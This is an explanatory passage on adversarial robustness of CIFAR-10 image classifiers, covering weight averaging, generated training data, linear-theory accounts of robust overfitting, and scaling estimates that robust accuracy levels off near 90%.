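Rebuffi and colleagues tried to reduce robust overfitting without extra data by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights over recent training steps instead of the latest weights. Rice and colleagues had found in 2020 that augmentation alone did not improve on early stopping. Combined with weight averaging, augmentation raised robust accuracy substantially, so it had failed earlier partly because it was used without weight averaging. The most effective augmentations built new images from parts of others.

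Gowal and colleagues trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training set and added the generated images to the training data. All the information in those images came from the 50,000 originals or the design of the generator, yet robust accuracy rose by several points. Wang and colleagues repeated the approach with newer diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Xing cites both as achieving the highest robust accuracies at the time, between 65% and 70%.

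These figures are peaks, and a higher peak does not show that a network loses less robustness afterwards. But Wang and colleagues found that the robustness gap between the best and final checkpoints also shrank as they added more generated images. A possible reason from linear theory is that training on a larger pool reuses each image less often, which brings it closer to Sabelli's setting, where every step uses a new point. The unlabelled images that Rice and colleagues added may have reduced overfitting for the same reason.

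The same reasoning does not explain the higher peak. In Xing's linear model, generated inputs cannot improve the direction of the weights, even though they follow the true distribution exactly. A network may gain more because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, as in the analysis of Raghunathan and colleagues, or because it learns its features, which are fixed in a linear model. No theorem supports either explanation for networks of this kind.

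Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Their fitted curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly with more computation and level off near 90%. They also showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of those images no longer matched their original labels. Some attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 are therefore not consistent, and no amount of data would give a network a valid reason to assign those images their original labels.
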